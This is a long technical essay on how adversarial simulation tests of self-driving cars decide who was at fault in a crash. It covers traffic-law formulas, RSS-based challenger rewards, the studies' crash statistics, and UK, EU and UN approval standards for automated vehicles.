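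Under *product liability*, the injured person has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but often does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. A car could have a defective design without breaking any traffic rule, and it could break a rule for some other reason, such as its owner's failure to repair a sensor. Mondaq's *Consultation On The Wider Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an article for insurers, says that liability in Britain may increasingly involve manufacturers, software developers and fleet operators as software takes over the driving.

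A finding from a simulation settles none of these three questions, partly because there is no real victim. Negligence depends on what people and companies did. For an automated vehicle, this often means their decisions about design, testing and release, none of which happen inside the simulation. Comparative fault requires two parties whose conduct a court can weigh, but the challenger is a program trained to cause trouble, so its share of the fault is weak evidence of what a real driver would owe. Product liability depends on the product as sold, the actual accident and often which other designs were feasible.

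Simulation results can still be evidence. If a company's simulations showed its car turning across oncoming traffic and the company released the software unchanged, an injured person's lawyer would want to obtain those results.

### One rule as a formula

A simulation can establish that a car broke a rule if someone has written the rule in a form that a computer can check. *LawBreaker* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2022) does this for Chinese traffic law. It uses a language based on *signal temporal logic*, which describes how quantities such as speed change over time. Besides "and", "or" and "not", the language has operators for time, such as G, which means that something is always true, and F[0,3], which means that it becomes true at some point in the next three time steps. A program evaluates each formula over a *trace*, a moment-by-moment record of the simulation.

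Article 38 also covers yellow lights, and its rule is short: "vehicles that have crossed the stop line can continue to pass". By implication, other vehicles should stop. Sun and colleagues split this into two conditions, one for cars at or past the line and one for cars just before it. The second, slightly simplified, is

G( light is yellow ∧ 0 < distance to stop line ≤ 3.5 → F[0,3] (speed < 0.5) )

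One condition requires the car to slow to below 0.5 km/h within three time steps whenever the light is yellow and the line is no more than 3.5 metres ahead. The other requires a car that has reached the line to be moving faster than 0.5 km/h within two time steps.

None of these numbers is in the law. Sun and colleagues point out that Article 38 does not specify how quickly a car should cross the junction, and that a test needs a definite answer. They let users change the values. The choice of values matters. A car travelling at 50 km/h and braking at 8 m/s² needs 12 metres to stop, so if the light turns yellow when the car is 3 metres from the line, driving on is sensible, but the formula counts it as a violation. A strictly literal reading of Article 38 might too, but a police officer has some discretion. The condition also does not specify where the car must stop, so a car that stops just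 past the line satisfies it.

The translation also turned permissions into duties. Article 38 allows a car that has crossed the line to continue, while the formula requires it to. The law also permits right turns on red if they do not hinder anyone, but the formula for this clause requires the car to start moving when the way is clear. A car that waits for green therefore violates the formula but not the law. *ROMAN* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reuses this formula as its example.

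A formula can also measure how close a car came to breaking a rule. If the limit is 80 km/h, a run in which the car reaches 85 breaks the rule by 5, and a run that peaks at 78 falls 2 short. A search can then build on the run that peaked at 78 rather than one that peaked at 60. Sun and colleagues also wrote a procedure that lists the ways to break each formula. For example, a rule of the form "if a or b, then c" can fail because a happened without c or because b happened without c, and the search looks for both.

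### What the searches found

Sun and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to look for violations by two versions of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system. They identified 60 relevant rules in the Chinese regulations and could express 57 as formulas. They could test only 24, mainly because the simulator's maps lacked features such as railway crossings. They could test none of the 12 highway rules, which is a serious gap because so much adversarial testing takes place on simulated highways.

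Apollo broke 14 of the 24 traffic laws. It rushed through yellow lights, or hesitated at them until they turned red. It also drove fast in heavy rain and fog, and misjudged its distance from buses while overtaking. There was also a crash in 173 tests, 77 with version 5.0 and 96 with version 6.0, which uses deep learning and drives more aggressively. Out of 82 possible kinds of violation, the search found on average only one to five more than randomly generated tests did, depending on the scenario and the version of Apollo.

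The figure of 173 is weaker evidence of fault than it seems. Sun and colleagues describe these violations as causing accidents, but they require only that a violation and a crash occurred in the same run. If Apollo broke a rule about warning lights and another car later ran into it for an unrelated reason, the run would qualify. The search can also set the speeds and paths of other vehicles and put obstacles anywhere, and the paper's examples include a meteorite on a crosswalk. Some of the crashes surely were Apollo's fault, such as one in which it rushed a yellow light despite having room to stop. To find out how many, someone would have to rerun each encounter without the violation and see whether the crash still happened.

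One way to rule out bad driving by others as the cause of a violation is to leave the traffic unchanged. *Natural Adversaries* (2024) changed only the placement of roadside objects, and kept it within road design guidelines. Apollo still broke every law it had broken in LawBreaker's tests, and one more, and those violations are hard to blame on a hostile driver.

Chi and colleagues instead turned to more complicated traffic. They criticise an earlier tool, ABLE, for poorly modelling how several vehicles interact; it produced no overtaking violations in ten hours. Their own generator prioritises dangerous violations. A language model scores each violation from 0 to 4 for severity and for how often it occurs. The violation's weight is the product of the two scores, divided by 4. Their tests led Apollo to violate all 81 of the clauses they used, while at junctions of two-way roads ABLE missed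 three and LawBreaker eight. High-risk violations made up 18.25% of their results, compared with 15.5% for ABLE and 1.75% for LawBreaker. However, the weights measure only risk, and other traffic may have forced the car into a high-risk violation.

Writing the formulas by hand is slow. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Semantic Modeling and Cooperative Evolutionary Fuzzing for Traffic Violation Scenario Generation*, used language models to turn ten Chinese and American traffic rules into test conditions. Their search found that Apollo violated all ten, and took an average of 5.1 minutes per rule. The best earlier tool, VioHawk, found violations of nine and took 9.0 minutes.

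Their work also shows how easily translating a law into a test can lose the facts that decide fault. One example is the rule that vehicles must not enter a crosswalk while a pedestrian is crossing. The compact version of the test reports a violation whenever someone is walking and the car is moving on the crosswalk. A car that was already there when the pedestrian stepped out would fail, although it did not enter while anyone was crossing. A longer version records the car's approach and entry. The format in which Liu and colleagues describe each scenario also has a field for the road user who broke the law, but the only value it permits is the tested system.

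Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, call it *false rejection* when a test fails a car over a situation it could not have handled. They want tests to assume that other road users obey traffic rules, and to leave the car at least one manoeuvre that works. They also warn against *false acceptance*. For example, if a car can drive through a green light without changing speed, a careful driving system and a reckless one will both pass.

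### Vague terms, exceptions and conflicting rules

Traffic law often uses vague phrases such as "safe distance" and "due care". The vagueness is useful because it lets a court take account of fog, worn tyres or a ball rolling into the road. A formula, however, has to define in advance what counts as a safe distance or due care.

Even "safe distance" has several candidate values within one country. At 100 km/h, the German rule of thumb (half the speedometer reading, in metres) gives 50 metres. The German schedule of fines for following too closely starts only below 25 metres, half that distance. RSS, with the parameters of the earlier worked example, requires 73 metres between two cars at that speed. A tested system that follows at 40 metres would avoid a fine but would be too close under both the rule of thumb and RSS.

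Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025) suggest in *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* that temporal logic helps with terms like "sufficient" distance because it can give the degree of compliance as well as a verdict. Testers can then see whether a car missed the standard by 2 metres or by 20. But somebody still has to choose the threshold from which that degree is measured.

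Other terms are harder to define precisely. Article 42 of the Chinese regulations requires drivers at a flashing yellow light to proceed only after "confirming safety". Sun and colleagues wrote a formula for this but let users add conditions, for instance about pedestrians ahead, so two laboratories could test the same article and reach different results. Sun and colleagues gave up on writing a formula for Article 65, which requires drivers to obey the instructions of ferry staff.

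Rules also have exceptions, and they can conflict. Suppose a challenger swerves into the tested system's lane and the only escape is across a solid line. A program that checks each rule separately will record a lane-marking violation if the tested system crosses the line, but not if it stays in its lane and the cars collide. Early researchers handled exceptions with deontic logic, treating laws as obligations that a driver may sometimes break with justification. A later idea is the *rulebook*, which ranks the rules so that a vehicle breaks a less important one to keep a more important one. As Manas and colleagues describe it, a rulebook might place avoiding collisions above staying in the centre of the lane. In one version, every rule belongs to a ranked group, so any two rules can be compared.

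Ranking the rules by priority would clear the car that crossed the line, but some cases are harder. A car might have to choose between braking hard in front of a lorry and mounting an empty pavement. Traffic codes seldom specify which rule takes priority, so whoever writes the rulebook has to decide a question that the legislature left open.

### Legal standards for automated driving in late 2026

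Regulators who approve automated vehicles require them to obey traffic law and also to cope with other people's mistakes.

In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 allows the government to authorise a vehicle for self-driving only if it can travel autonomously, "safely and legally". A vehicle meets the legal part of this test if its risk of committing a traffic infraction is acceptably low. The Act also requires the government to write a statement of safety principles, with the aim that automated vehicles will be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The draft statement, published in June in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), sets the minimum at that level.

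The principles are not yet in force. According to an October 2026 note by the trade association techUK, *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, the government had yet to analyse the responses to its consultation, and Parliament must approve the final statement before it takes effect. Many provisions of the Act were also not in force at the start of the year, according to Mondaq's *Robotaxis, ADAS And The Regulatory Framework For Self-driving Vehicles In Great Britain*.

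The first of the ten draft principles is obedience to traffic law and the Highway Code. The third requires vehicles to predict and detect hazards and to take timely action to avoid or minimise harm, with no exception for hazards that someone else created. Britain's Law Commissions had earlier put forward three possible standards, including a human driver "who does not cause a fault accident". A vehicle might meet that standard even if it regularly failed to brake for people who ran red lights. Under the draft principles, it would be judged by whether a careful and competent driver would have seen the danger and responded. A test that keeps only crashes in which the tested system broke a rule will miss failures to respond to hazards that others created.

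The draft describes behaviours and gives test designers no threshold to program. The Department for Transport considered a numerical target, such as a given percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but expects deployments in the next few years to be too small for statistically significant results. techUK supports this approach but wants further guidance, and asks the government to judge behaviour proportionately and in context.

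The European Union's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 already sets binding rules for approving fully automated vehicles. Manufacturers must demonstrate that the driving system is free of unreasonable safety risks to occupants and other road users, in the relevant scenarios and throughout the system's life. The technical requirements include emergency braking or steering to avoid reasonably foreseeable collisions. This duty depends on what was foreseeable, which plainly includes a careless driver cutting in.

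A United Nations regulation on automated driving systems would apply in many more countries. UN News (2026) reported in June that it requires these systems to drive at least as well as a competent human driver. The regulation was not yet in force in early December. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave participating countries six months to object, and the regulation will be adopted unless more than a fifth of them do. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes a parallel set of global rules that takes the same approach. Under both, the manufacturer submits a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough, and an authority or designated assessor reviews it.

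The UN rules also cover crashes that are not the vehicle's fault. The system must avoid collisions with safety-relevant objects as well as comply with traffic law. Shoosmiths' *UN automated driving regulation*, a law firm's summary, adds that the system must respond appropriately in critical scenarios as well as normal ones. The required response depends on what a competent and careful driver would do. UN Regulation 157, an older rule for automated lane keeping, includes numerical driver models for such judgements, but the new regulation gives manufacturers more freedom. The draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* treats the careful driver as a general concept. Manufacturers must explain how they apply it, and the guidance does not presume that any one approach is better. Two manufacturers could therefore choose different models of a careful driver and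 disagree about whether a car should have avoided the same cut-in.

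## Training a challenger to be rewarded only for the other car's fault

Test designers can apply a fault rule after a test to sort the crashes, or build it into the challenger's reward so that the challenger learns to cause crashes that are the tested system's fault under the rule. In 2019, Corso and colleagues built one such rule, RSS, into the reward used in a method called adaptive stress testing.

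### Adaptive stress testing with RSS

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely way for a system to fail. Engineers first used it on aircraft collision-avoidance systems. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) applied it to a car approaching a crosswalk at 25 miles an hour. The challenger in this test is a search program that controls both how the pedestrians accelerate and the errors in the car's measurements of their positions and speeds.

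In the version that Corso and colleagues started from, the reward has three parts:

- 0 when the run reaches a collision
- −M at every step before that, where M measures how unusual the step's accelerations and sensor errors are
- −10,000 − 1,000 × d if the run ends without a collision, where d is the distance between car and pedestrian

M is the Mahalanobis distance. For a single quantity, it is the distance from the average divided by the standard deviation, so an acceleration three standard deviations from the average scores 3. The large penalty at the end pushes the program to find a collision, and the small penalties along the way favour the collision that needs the least unusual behaviour.

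This reward does not depend on fault, and Koren and colleagues blamed the pedestrian for the crashes in two of their three scenarios. In one of these, the pedestrian walked into the road and then turned towards the car. In the scenario where they blamed the car, its software ignored anyone who had not yet stepped off the kerb. They suggested that it should look beyond the edge of the road, and conceded that their driving model was not safe. With deep reinforcement learning, the crash they blamed on the car had a total penalty of only 1.7 for unusual behaviour, compared with 62 and 52 for the other two, so a pedestrian walking almost normally was enough to expose the defect. Three scenarios are too few to show that this holds in general. Koren and colleagues concluded that the search should count only collisions for which the tested system was responsible, and that this would require a formal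 model of responsibility.

Corso and colleagues used RSS as that model. At each time step, a program checks whether the car is making the proper response. If f is the share of steps in which it is not, a run counts as a failure only if it ends in a collision and

f > f_crit

where f_crit is a threshold that the tester chooses, from 0 up to but not including 1. They also replaced the distance d in the final penalty with f, on the assumption that runs with more improper steps are more likely to end in a collision. As printed, the formula subtracts f, so a run without a qualifying crash scores lower the worse the car behaved. This is the opposite of what they intended and is probably a misprint.

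Their RSS parameters let the car brake late but require it to brake hard. They set the response time to zero, because the simulated car reacts without delay, and the required braking to 0.7 g, or about 6.9 m/s². At 11.1 m/s (25 miles an hour), the car therefore has no duty to brake for a pedestrian until it is 9 metres away. With the parameters from the earlier worked example, the duty would begin at about 26 metres.

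In the main experiment, with one pedestrian, Corso and colleagues trained one challenger on the original reward and another on the RSS reward. They sampled 1,000 action sequences and recorded the ones that ended in a collision. With the original reward, the car was not at fault in the most common crashes. In a typical one, the car slowed down and the pedestrian walked into its side. With the RSS reward, the car behaved improperly at some point in every crash, and in most crashes it did so for more than 25% of the time steps.

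The reward clearly changed what the search found. However, the same rule defined both the reward and the measure of success, so the result shows that the training worked, but not that an engineer or a court would agree with the verdicts. The sequences for each reward also came from a single trained challenger, so many of the crashes may be variations of one strategy.

The share of improper steps is an odd measure of fault, too. A car that drives properly for nine seconds and then fails to brake in the tenth has a share of only 10%, even though that failure may have caused the crash. The rule also checks only the car's behavior, so a run counts as the car's failure even if the pedestrian behaved just as badly.

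Corso and colleagues tried a different reward in a scenario with two cars and two pedestrians, where a failure meant coming within half a metre. The original reward produced 25 failures, and in all of them a pedestrian moved too close to a stopped car. They then gave the search extra reward for failures unlike those it had already found. Of the 25 failures this produced, pedestrians caused 15, the leading car caused four by not braking enough, and the second car caused six by following too closely. Rewarding variety therefore found some real defects without anyone having to define fault. The researchers left combining the two rewards for future work.

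### When the tester supplies the sensor error

To illustrate the RSS reward, Corso and colleagues show a run in which a pedestrian walks out and the car fails to stop at all. They attribute the failure to sensor noise and describe the car as "clearly to blame for this collision". But the search program had chosen that noise to cause a crash.

The car is at fault under RSS because the program applies the rules to the true positions, which required the car to brake. But the car acted on the measured positions, and may have been driving correctly given those. In Koren and colleagues' version of the driving model, the car responds only to pedestrians in the road, so a small measurement error could make someone who has just stepped off the kerb appear to be still on the pavement.

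Whether the car is at fault depends on what is being tested and how realistic the sensor error is. In a test of the whole vehicle, the sensors are part of what is being tested, so the manufacturer can't excuse a crash by blaming an error its sensors often make. In a test of the planning software alone, the tester has given the planner false information, so a crash shows at most that the planner leaves too little margin for such errors. If real sensors never make errors that large, the crash is not evidence against the vehicle or the planner.

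The penalty M discourages improbable noise only as well as the assumed noise model matches a real sensor. It also lets the search trade one kind of unlikely event for another, for example by using a larger sensor error so that the pedestrian can walk normally. A tester could separate the causes by rerunning the encounter with the same pedestrian and no noise. If the car then stopped, the crash would be due to sensing or the planner's handling of uncertainty, not to a planner that ignores detected pedestrians. Corso and colleagues do not report such a rerun.

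### A challenger on the highway

Zhang and colleagues avoided this difficulty by giving the tested system accurate positions and changing only the traffic. They simulated a three-lane highway and tested a lane-changing policy from earlier work by two members of the team. The policy had learned to keep a safe distance, stay in the middle of its lane and drive near a desired speed. A separate safety check replaces any action that conflicts with traffic rules. The policy was trained without a challenger and stays fixed throughout.

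At each step, the tested system receives 20 numbers: its own sideways position and speed, and three numbers for each of the six nearest cars. The challenger receives 24, because it also observes the tested system as a seventh car and is told which action the tested system has chosen. Zhang and colleagues call this a "black-box attack" because the challenger cannot inspect the tested system's policy. Knowing the chosen action still gives the challenger a considerable advantage over a human driver, who may notice a turn signal or a drift towards the lane marking but cannot see another driver's decision.

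The challenger learns by double deep Q-learning. A neural network estimates Q(s, a), the total reward the challenger can expect if it takes action a in state s and then chooses well. Training moves these estimates towards

Q(s, a) = r + 0.9 × max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state and the maximum is over the possible next actions a′. The factor of 0.9 makes later rewards count for less. Plain Q-learning tends to be over-optimistic, because the highest of several uncertain estimates is often one that is too high. The "double" version reduces this by using one network to choose the next action and another to estimate its value.

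Zhang and colleagues trained the challenger for 100,000 episodes of up to 200 one-second steps, and repeated the training ten times to check that the results were stable. Crashes that were the tested system's fault were rare, so the team stored them in a separate memory to let the network learn from them more often.

The program assigns fault from the two cars' positions one step before the crash, and also checks whether the responsible car made a *minimal evasive effort*. A car that hits another in the lane it is entering should abandon the manoeuvre, and so should the left-hand car when both enter the middle lane from opposite sides. The program treats any other crash as a rear-end crash, in which the rear car should brake hard. The idea of minimal evasive effort comes from a later Mobileye paper on RSS, where it means extra caution in situations that might otherwise lead to shared responsibility.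 Zhang and colleagues reduced it to one action in one step and require it only of the responsible car.

The challenger gets the most reward when the tested system is at fault and made no effort to avoid the crash. Zhang and colleagues consider these crashes the most harmful and the ones where the policy's last action most needs revision. The challenger loses reward when it is at fault itself. It also loses 0.05 at every step, and 1 if the tested system gets away from it.

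To measure the effect, they ran the tested system with 10, 15 and 20 cars on the road, both with and without a challenger, for a million episodes in each of the six settings. The table gives the reward for each failure code and the number of crashes without and with the challenger.

| Code | What happened | Reward | 10 cars | 15 cars | 20 cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Other car at fault, no evasive effort | −1 (−0.8 if both were entering the middle lane) | not reported | not reported | not reported |
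| 1 | Other car at fault, made an effort | −0.5 (−0.3 if both were entering the middle lane) | 0 → 657 | 0 → 448 | 0 → 598 |
| 2 | Tested system hit the car ahead without braking hard | +1 | 0 → 239 | 0 → 172 | 0 → 168 |
| 3 | Tested system hit the car ahead while braking hard | +0.5 | 5 → 186 | 14 → 164 | 12 → 139 |
| 4 | Tested system changed lanes into a car and did not try to abandon the move | +1 | 0 → 78 | 0 → 45 | 0 → 32 |
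| 5 | Tested system changed lanes into a car while trying to abandon the move | +0.5 | 46 → 156 | 55 → 88 | 33 → 64 |
| 6 | Both entered the middle lane, tested system from the left, and it did not try to abandon the move | +0.8 | 0 → 504 | 0 → 283 | 0 → 273 |
| 7 | Both entered the middle lane, tested system from the left, and it tried to abandon the move | +0.3 | 0 → 9 | 0 → 3 | 0 → 1 |

Zhang and colleagues emphasise codes 2, 4 and 6, in which the tested system was mainly responsible and made no effort to avoid the crash. There were no such crashes without a challenger. With a challenger, and 10 cars on the road, there were 239 crashes under code 2, 78 under code 4 and 504 under code 6. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a policy that is safe in ordinary traffic can be fragile even when the cars around it behave acceptably.

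### How many of these crashes were the tested system's fault?

Zhang and colleagues describe codes 1 to 7 as crashes for which the tested system was responsible, but they define code 1 as a crash for which the other car was responsible. Code 1 is the largest category in every setting with a challenger. With 10 cars, it accounts for 657 of the 1,829 crashes, and in 656 of those 657 the other car was the challenger. The challenger therefore caused more than a third of the 10-car crashes, although its training was supposed to discourage this.

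The reward values may explain this. A challenger that follows the tested system and never causes a crash loses 0.05 at each step, with each later step counting 0.9 times as much as the one before. Over a long episode this adds up to −0.05 / (1 − 0.9) = −0.5, the same as the reward for a typical code 1 crash. A challenger that expects no better crash therefore loses nothing by causing one itself, as long as it tries to evade at the last moment. If the tested system is about to get away, which carries a penalty of 1, causing the crash is the better choice. It is also better than following harmlessly when both cars are entering the middle lane, because the penalty for code 1 is then only 0.3. Zhang and colleagues do not discuss these incentives, and the network may not have learned the values precisely, but a larger penalty for code 1 would have been easy to try.

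Leaving out the number of code 0 crashes also makes it impossible to work out what share of all the crashes the challenger produced were the tested system's fault. Code 0 covers crashes in which the other car was at fault and did nothing to prevent them, so it includes the plain attacks that the reward was meant to eliminate.

Even without code 1, the challenger raised the number of crashes with 10 cars about 23-fold, from 51 to 1,172. Crashes were still rare, at roughly one in every 850 episodes, each of which could last more than three minutes.

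Of those 1,172 crashes, 504 have code 6, meaning that both cars entered the middle lane at once. The tested system is "mainly" responsible for these only under the Chinese priority rule. All 504 involved the challenger, which received information about the tested system's action and could time its own lane change to match, while the tested system had no such information. Excluding codes 6 and 7 leaves 659 crashes in which the tested system alone is at fault under the rules, about 13 times as many as without a challenger. This is the safest figure to take from the table, though it still depends on judging each crash from a single step.

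That single step matters because RSS assigns fault by the order of events. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they left out blame time, and their reward table contains no safe distances either. A challenger that cuts in sharply can therefore earn a reward of at least 0.5 if it is clear of the lane marking one step before impact, even though it would be at fault under full RSS. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a future version could use all of RSS and give the challenger a recurrent network, which retains information from earlier steps.

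The challenger also has no duty to avoid a crash when the tested system is at fault, although rule five of RSS would require it to do so if it safely could. If the tested system begins to move into the challenger's lane, the challenger can speed up to close the gap and still receive the full reward. Zhang and colleagues say they could define a minimal evasive effort for the blameless car in the same way, but left it out for simplicity.

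The challenger also caused few crashes indirectly. In earlier experiments, simulated humanoid robots had beaten their opponents by moving strangely instead of attacking, so Zhang and colleagues wondered whether a car could make another car crash without hitting it. With 10 cars on the road, only 97 of the 1,829 crashes were between the tested system and a car other than the challenger. Most of these happened while the tested system was changing lanes.

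Zhang and colleagues compare their challenger with having no challenger, but not with an ordinary crash-seeking one, so the results cannot show how much the fault-based reward contributed. A challenger rewarded for any crash might have produced just as many code 2 crashes, along with many useless ones. Corso and colleagues made this kind of comparison on a simpler problem.

In this study, the challenger's driving counts as socially acceptable if the tested system is at fault according to a table of positions. Nobody rated whether people would find the driving acceptable. A driver can avoid fault by that standard and still behave in a way most people would find hostile, such as matching another car's lane changes for three minutes.

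These figures come from the preprint of March 2020. Zhang and colleagues published the work that June at a workshop of CVPR, a computer vision conference. In the published abstract, they renamed the "attacker" a "challenger" and described the problem as one of "benign but out of distribution perturbations", meaning harmless behaviour that the tested system had not met in training. The new wording suits the aim better, since the challenger is meant to behave acceptably. The main claim was still that a policy that is safe in ordinary traffic has many crashes when the challenger is present.

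### Rewarding position instead of fault

In *AuthSim*, Yang, Lu and colleagues (2025) base the challenger's reward on its position in front of the tested system, without judging who is at fault. They expect crashes that start from a reasonable position to be mostly the tested system's fault.

They divide the road ahead of the tested system into three regions, and assume that the challenger keeps its current speed. In the *danger region*, the tested system would hit it even by braking fully at once. In the *boundary region*, the tested system can avoid a crash if it brakes fully after a short reaction time. In the *safety region*, gentle braking is not enough at the near edge but is enough at the far one. If u is the closing speed and b the strongest braking, their formula for the length of the danger region simplifies to

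u² / (2b)

They set b at 4 m/s² and the reaction time at 0.3 seconds, and assume the tested system may accelerate at 2 m/s² while reacting. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the danger region is 12.5 metres long and the boundary region ends at about 17 metres. The safety region extends to about 284 metres because they define gentle braking as only 0.2 m/s².

At each step, the challenger's reward is the area of its overlap with each region, multiplied by that region's weight. The weights are supposed to reflect how often real cars appear in each region, but Yang and colleagues considered the necessary data too expensive to collect. They chose the weights themselves instead, starting with equal weights, then raising the boundary region's and lowering the safety region's.

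They tested the method on a three-lane highway against four other methods. Three train the challenger in the same way but each rewards a different standard measure of danger: a short time to collision, a short time left to brake, or a high deceleration needed to avoid a crash. The fourth, NADE, imitates human driving data and makes dangerous manoeuvres more frequent. A crash counts as valid if the tested system ran into the other car and invalid if the other car ran into it. The last two columns of the table cover valid crashes that followed a lane change by another car.

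| Method | Crashes in 1,000 runs | Valid crashes | Average gap at cut-in | Average time from cut-in to crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NADE | 192 | 116 (60.4%) | 5.73 m | 0.53 s |
| Time to collision | 290 | 222 (76.6%) | 4.63 m | 0.49 s |
| Time to brake | 256 | 162 (63.3%) | 5.57 m | 0.63 s |
| Deceleration needed | 290 | 205 (70.7%) | 6.86 m | 0.59 s |
| AuthSim | 287 | 270 (94.1%) | 7.22 m | 0.75 s |

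(Yang and colleagues give slightly lower totals of valid crashes for three of the older methods elsewhere in the paper, such as 212 instead of 222 for time to collision. The difference is too small to affect the comparison.)

AuthSim's challenger rarely drove into the tested system, which is an improvement. It is much less clear whether the tested system was at fault in the other 270 crashes. In 232 of them, another car had just changed lanes in front of it. Under both traffic law and RSS, the first question is whether the driver who cut in was at fault, but a rule based on who ran into whom always assigns fault to the car behind. Zhang and colleagues at least examined the cars' positions one second before the crash.

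A crash also looks very hard to avoid in the average cut-in. A gap of 7.22 metres that closes in 0.75 seconds implies a closing speed of about 9.6 m/s. At that speed, the danger region, which Yang and colleagues define as the region where braking cannot help, is 11.6 metres long, so the typical crash would begin well inside it. Even a car that could brake at 8 m/s² with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds would need about 8.7 metres. This estimate is rough, because it combines two averages and assumes that the gap runs from bumper to bumper, but an attentive person needs about 0.75 seconds just to start braking. The longer gaps and times show that AuthSim's cut-ins were less extreme than the others. Yang and colleagues also treat them as evidence that the scenarios are authentic, but they did not compare the cut-ins with those of human drivers or put a competent driver in the tested system's place,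 as Xiao and colleagues later did with crashes from other generators.

### Several challengers and one crash

With one challenger, a fault rule assigns fault to one of two cars. Test designers can also use several challengers at once. In *Failure-Scenario Maker for Rule-Based Agent using Multi-agent Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi (2019) trained several together to make a rule-based driving program fail, and Zhang and colleagues proposed adding more challengers as a next step. With several challengers, one car can block the tested car's escape route while another causes the collision, or two can hit the tested car at nearly the same time.

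In *KG-ASG*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) try to keep such crashes interpretable by assigning each challenger a role in advance. Only one car, the *primary adversary*, may hit the tested system. Up to two *support vehicles* may reduce the tested system's room to escape, for example by blocking the next lane or pressing from behind, but may not touch it.

The method starts from nine-second scenes of real traffic from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, rebuilt in a simulator. A risk score first narrows the choice of cars. A small language model, fine-tuned on 1,500 examples of collision reasoning, then chooses the type of collision, the primary adversary and the role of each support vehicle. A separate program plans the paths. It proposes 32 for each challenger, discards those that break the rules on roads, signals, vehicle dynamics or collisions, and picks the highest-scoring path that remains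 for each role.

To test whether the roles mattered, Wang and colleagues compared the full method with an unguided version that had the same number of challengers. The unguided version caused a crash in 93.00% of scenes, but 43.60% of its results involved collisions with more than one car. The full method caused a crash in 92.60% of scenes, with no multiple collisions. In 92.20% of its scenes, only the primary adversary hit the tested system and there were no road or signal violations. The same was true in only 68.80% of scenes for an intermediate version that had the roles but did not strictly forbid support vehicles from colliding.

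The fall to zero is expected, because the program rejects any scenario with a second collision. This restriction hardly reduced the number of crashes, which is the more useful finding. The rules on vehicle dynamics were less effective. Even with all the constraints on, 13.00% of results broke the limit on acceleration and 19.40% the limit on sideways acceleration.

The method identifies which challenger made contact, but not which challengers caused the crash. Suppose the tested system could have escaped into the next lane if a support vehicle had not been there. By Chockler and Halpern's measure, the support vehicle and the primary adversary would each have a degree of responsibility of 1, since removing either would have prevented the crash. Wang and colleagues would attribute the crash to the primary adversary alone. This makes the crash easier to describe and reproduce, but leaves out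 the blocking that made the crash possible.

Wang and colleagues do not assess whether the tested system was at fault. In their main test, it could not meaningfully be at fault because it followed a recorded path and could not brake or swerve. When they used a learned driving policy instead, the success rate fell to 39.00%. Against three other controllers that could react, the challengers caused a crash in 39.00% to 47.40% of scenes on the first attempt.

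Allowing up to five retries raised those rates to between 51.80% and 55.40%. Each retry is adjusted to how the tested system escaped the previous attempt. If the system braked early, the next attempt delays the danger to leave less braking distance, and if it steered away, the next attempt blocks that side more firmly. A system that responds correctly therefore faces a harder version of the same encounter, and some of the additional crashes may have been unavoidable for any driver.

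## Generating only crashes that could physically have been avoided

Some test designers judge a crash only by whether the tested system could have prevented it, regardless of who broke a traffic rule. If the system could have prevented it, developers have something to examine.

The crudest check for whether a crash was avoidable uses only stopping distance. *An Agency-Directed Approach to Test Generation for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2019) simulates pedestrians who step in front of a car travelling at about 20 miles an hour. If one steps out within 12 metres of the car, or 1.33 seconds of travel, the crash counts as unavoidable and the test as uninteresting. This check takes little computation, but it wrongly discards crashes that the car could have steered around.

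### Searching for the border

Tuncali and Fainekos (2019), in *Rapidly-exploring Random Trees-based Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles*, search for the border between avoidable and unavoidable crashes, where a small change decides the outcome. Their score is lower for runs closer to it:

(1 + s) × (v² + t²)

Here s is the share of the struck side of the vehicle that makes contact, v is the relative speed at impact and t is the shortest time to collision during the run. In a crash, t is zero. In a near miss, s and v are the values for the crash that would have happened if both vehicles had kept going from the most dangerous moment. A crash at 10 m/s across the whole front of the car scores 200, while a scrape at 1 m/s across a tenth of it scores 1.1.

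To find low scores, the program grows a tree of short simulations. It picks a saved moment from an earlier run, gives the other cars a new stretch of path and simulates a little further. It tends to keep the result if the score fell or if the situation is unlike earlier ones. Tuncali and Fainekos compared this with their older method, which adjusts a fixed number of points on each path. On an open road, the older method got closer to the border, averaging a score of 12.5 against the tree's 17.7. When three other cars stood between the challenger and the tested system, the older method's challenger kept hitting them, so that method produced a crash with the tested system in only 2 of 100 runs, compared with 11 for the tree.

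The score measures how narrowly a crash happened, but not who could have prevented it. Tuncali and Fainekos count a crash as interesting if a small change to the tested system's control or to the other car's path would have avoided it. In the crowded test, one crash from the older method scored lower than all 11 from the tree. The challenger moved into the tested system's lane, accelerated and hit it from behind while it was trying to speed up and steer away. The gentle impact does not show that the tested system neglected anything.

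### Replaying the crash with a different driver

Calò, Arcaini and colleagues (2020) show more directly that a crash was avoidable in *Generating Avoidable Collision Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*. They worked with a path planner from an industrial partner, and they call a collision avoidable if some other configuration of the same planner avoids it. This judgement requires no expert knowledge of driving.

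The industrial practice was a two-step search, first for a collision and then for a configuration that avoids it. A joint search for both at once found more avoidable collisions, and sometimes found them when the two-step search found none, because a search only for collisions can settle on ones too severe for any configuration to avoid.

Finding settings that avoid the crash proves that it was avoidable, but a failed search proves little, since a better planner or a longer search might have succeeded. NII, the Japanese informatics institute where two of the researchers work, warns in a summary that settings found for one collision may not prevent others. In a follow-up, the team searched for settings that prevent several collisions while staying close to the original settings, which is more like what a developer needs.

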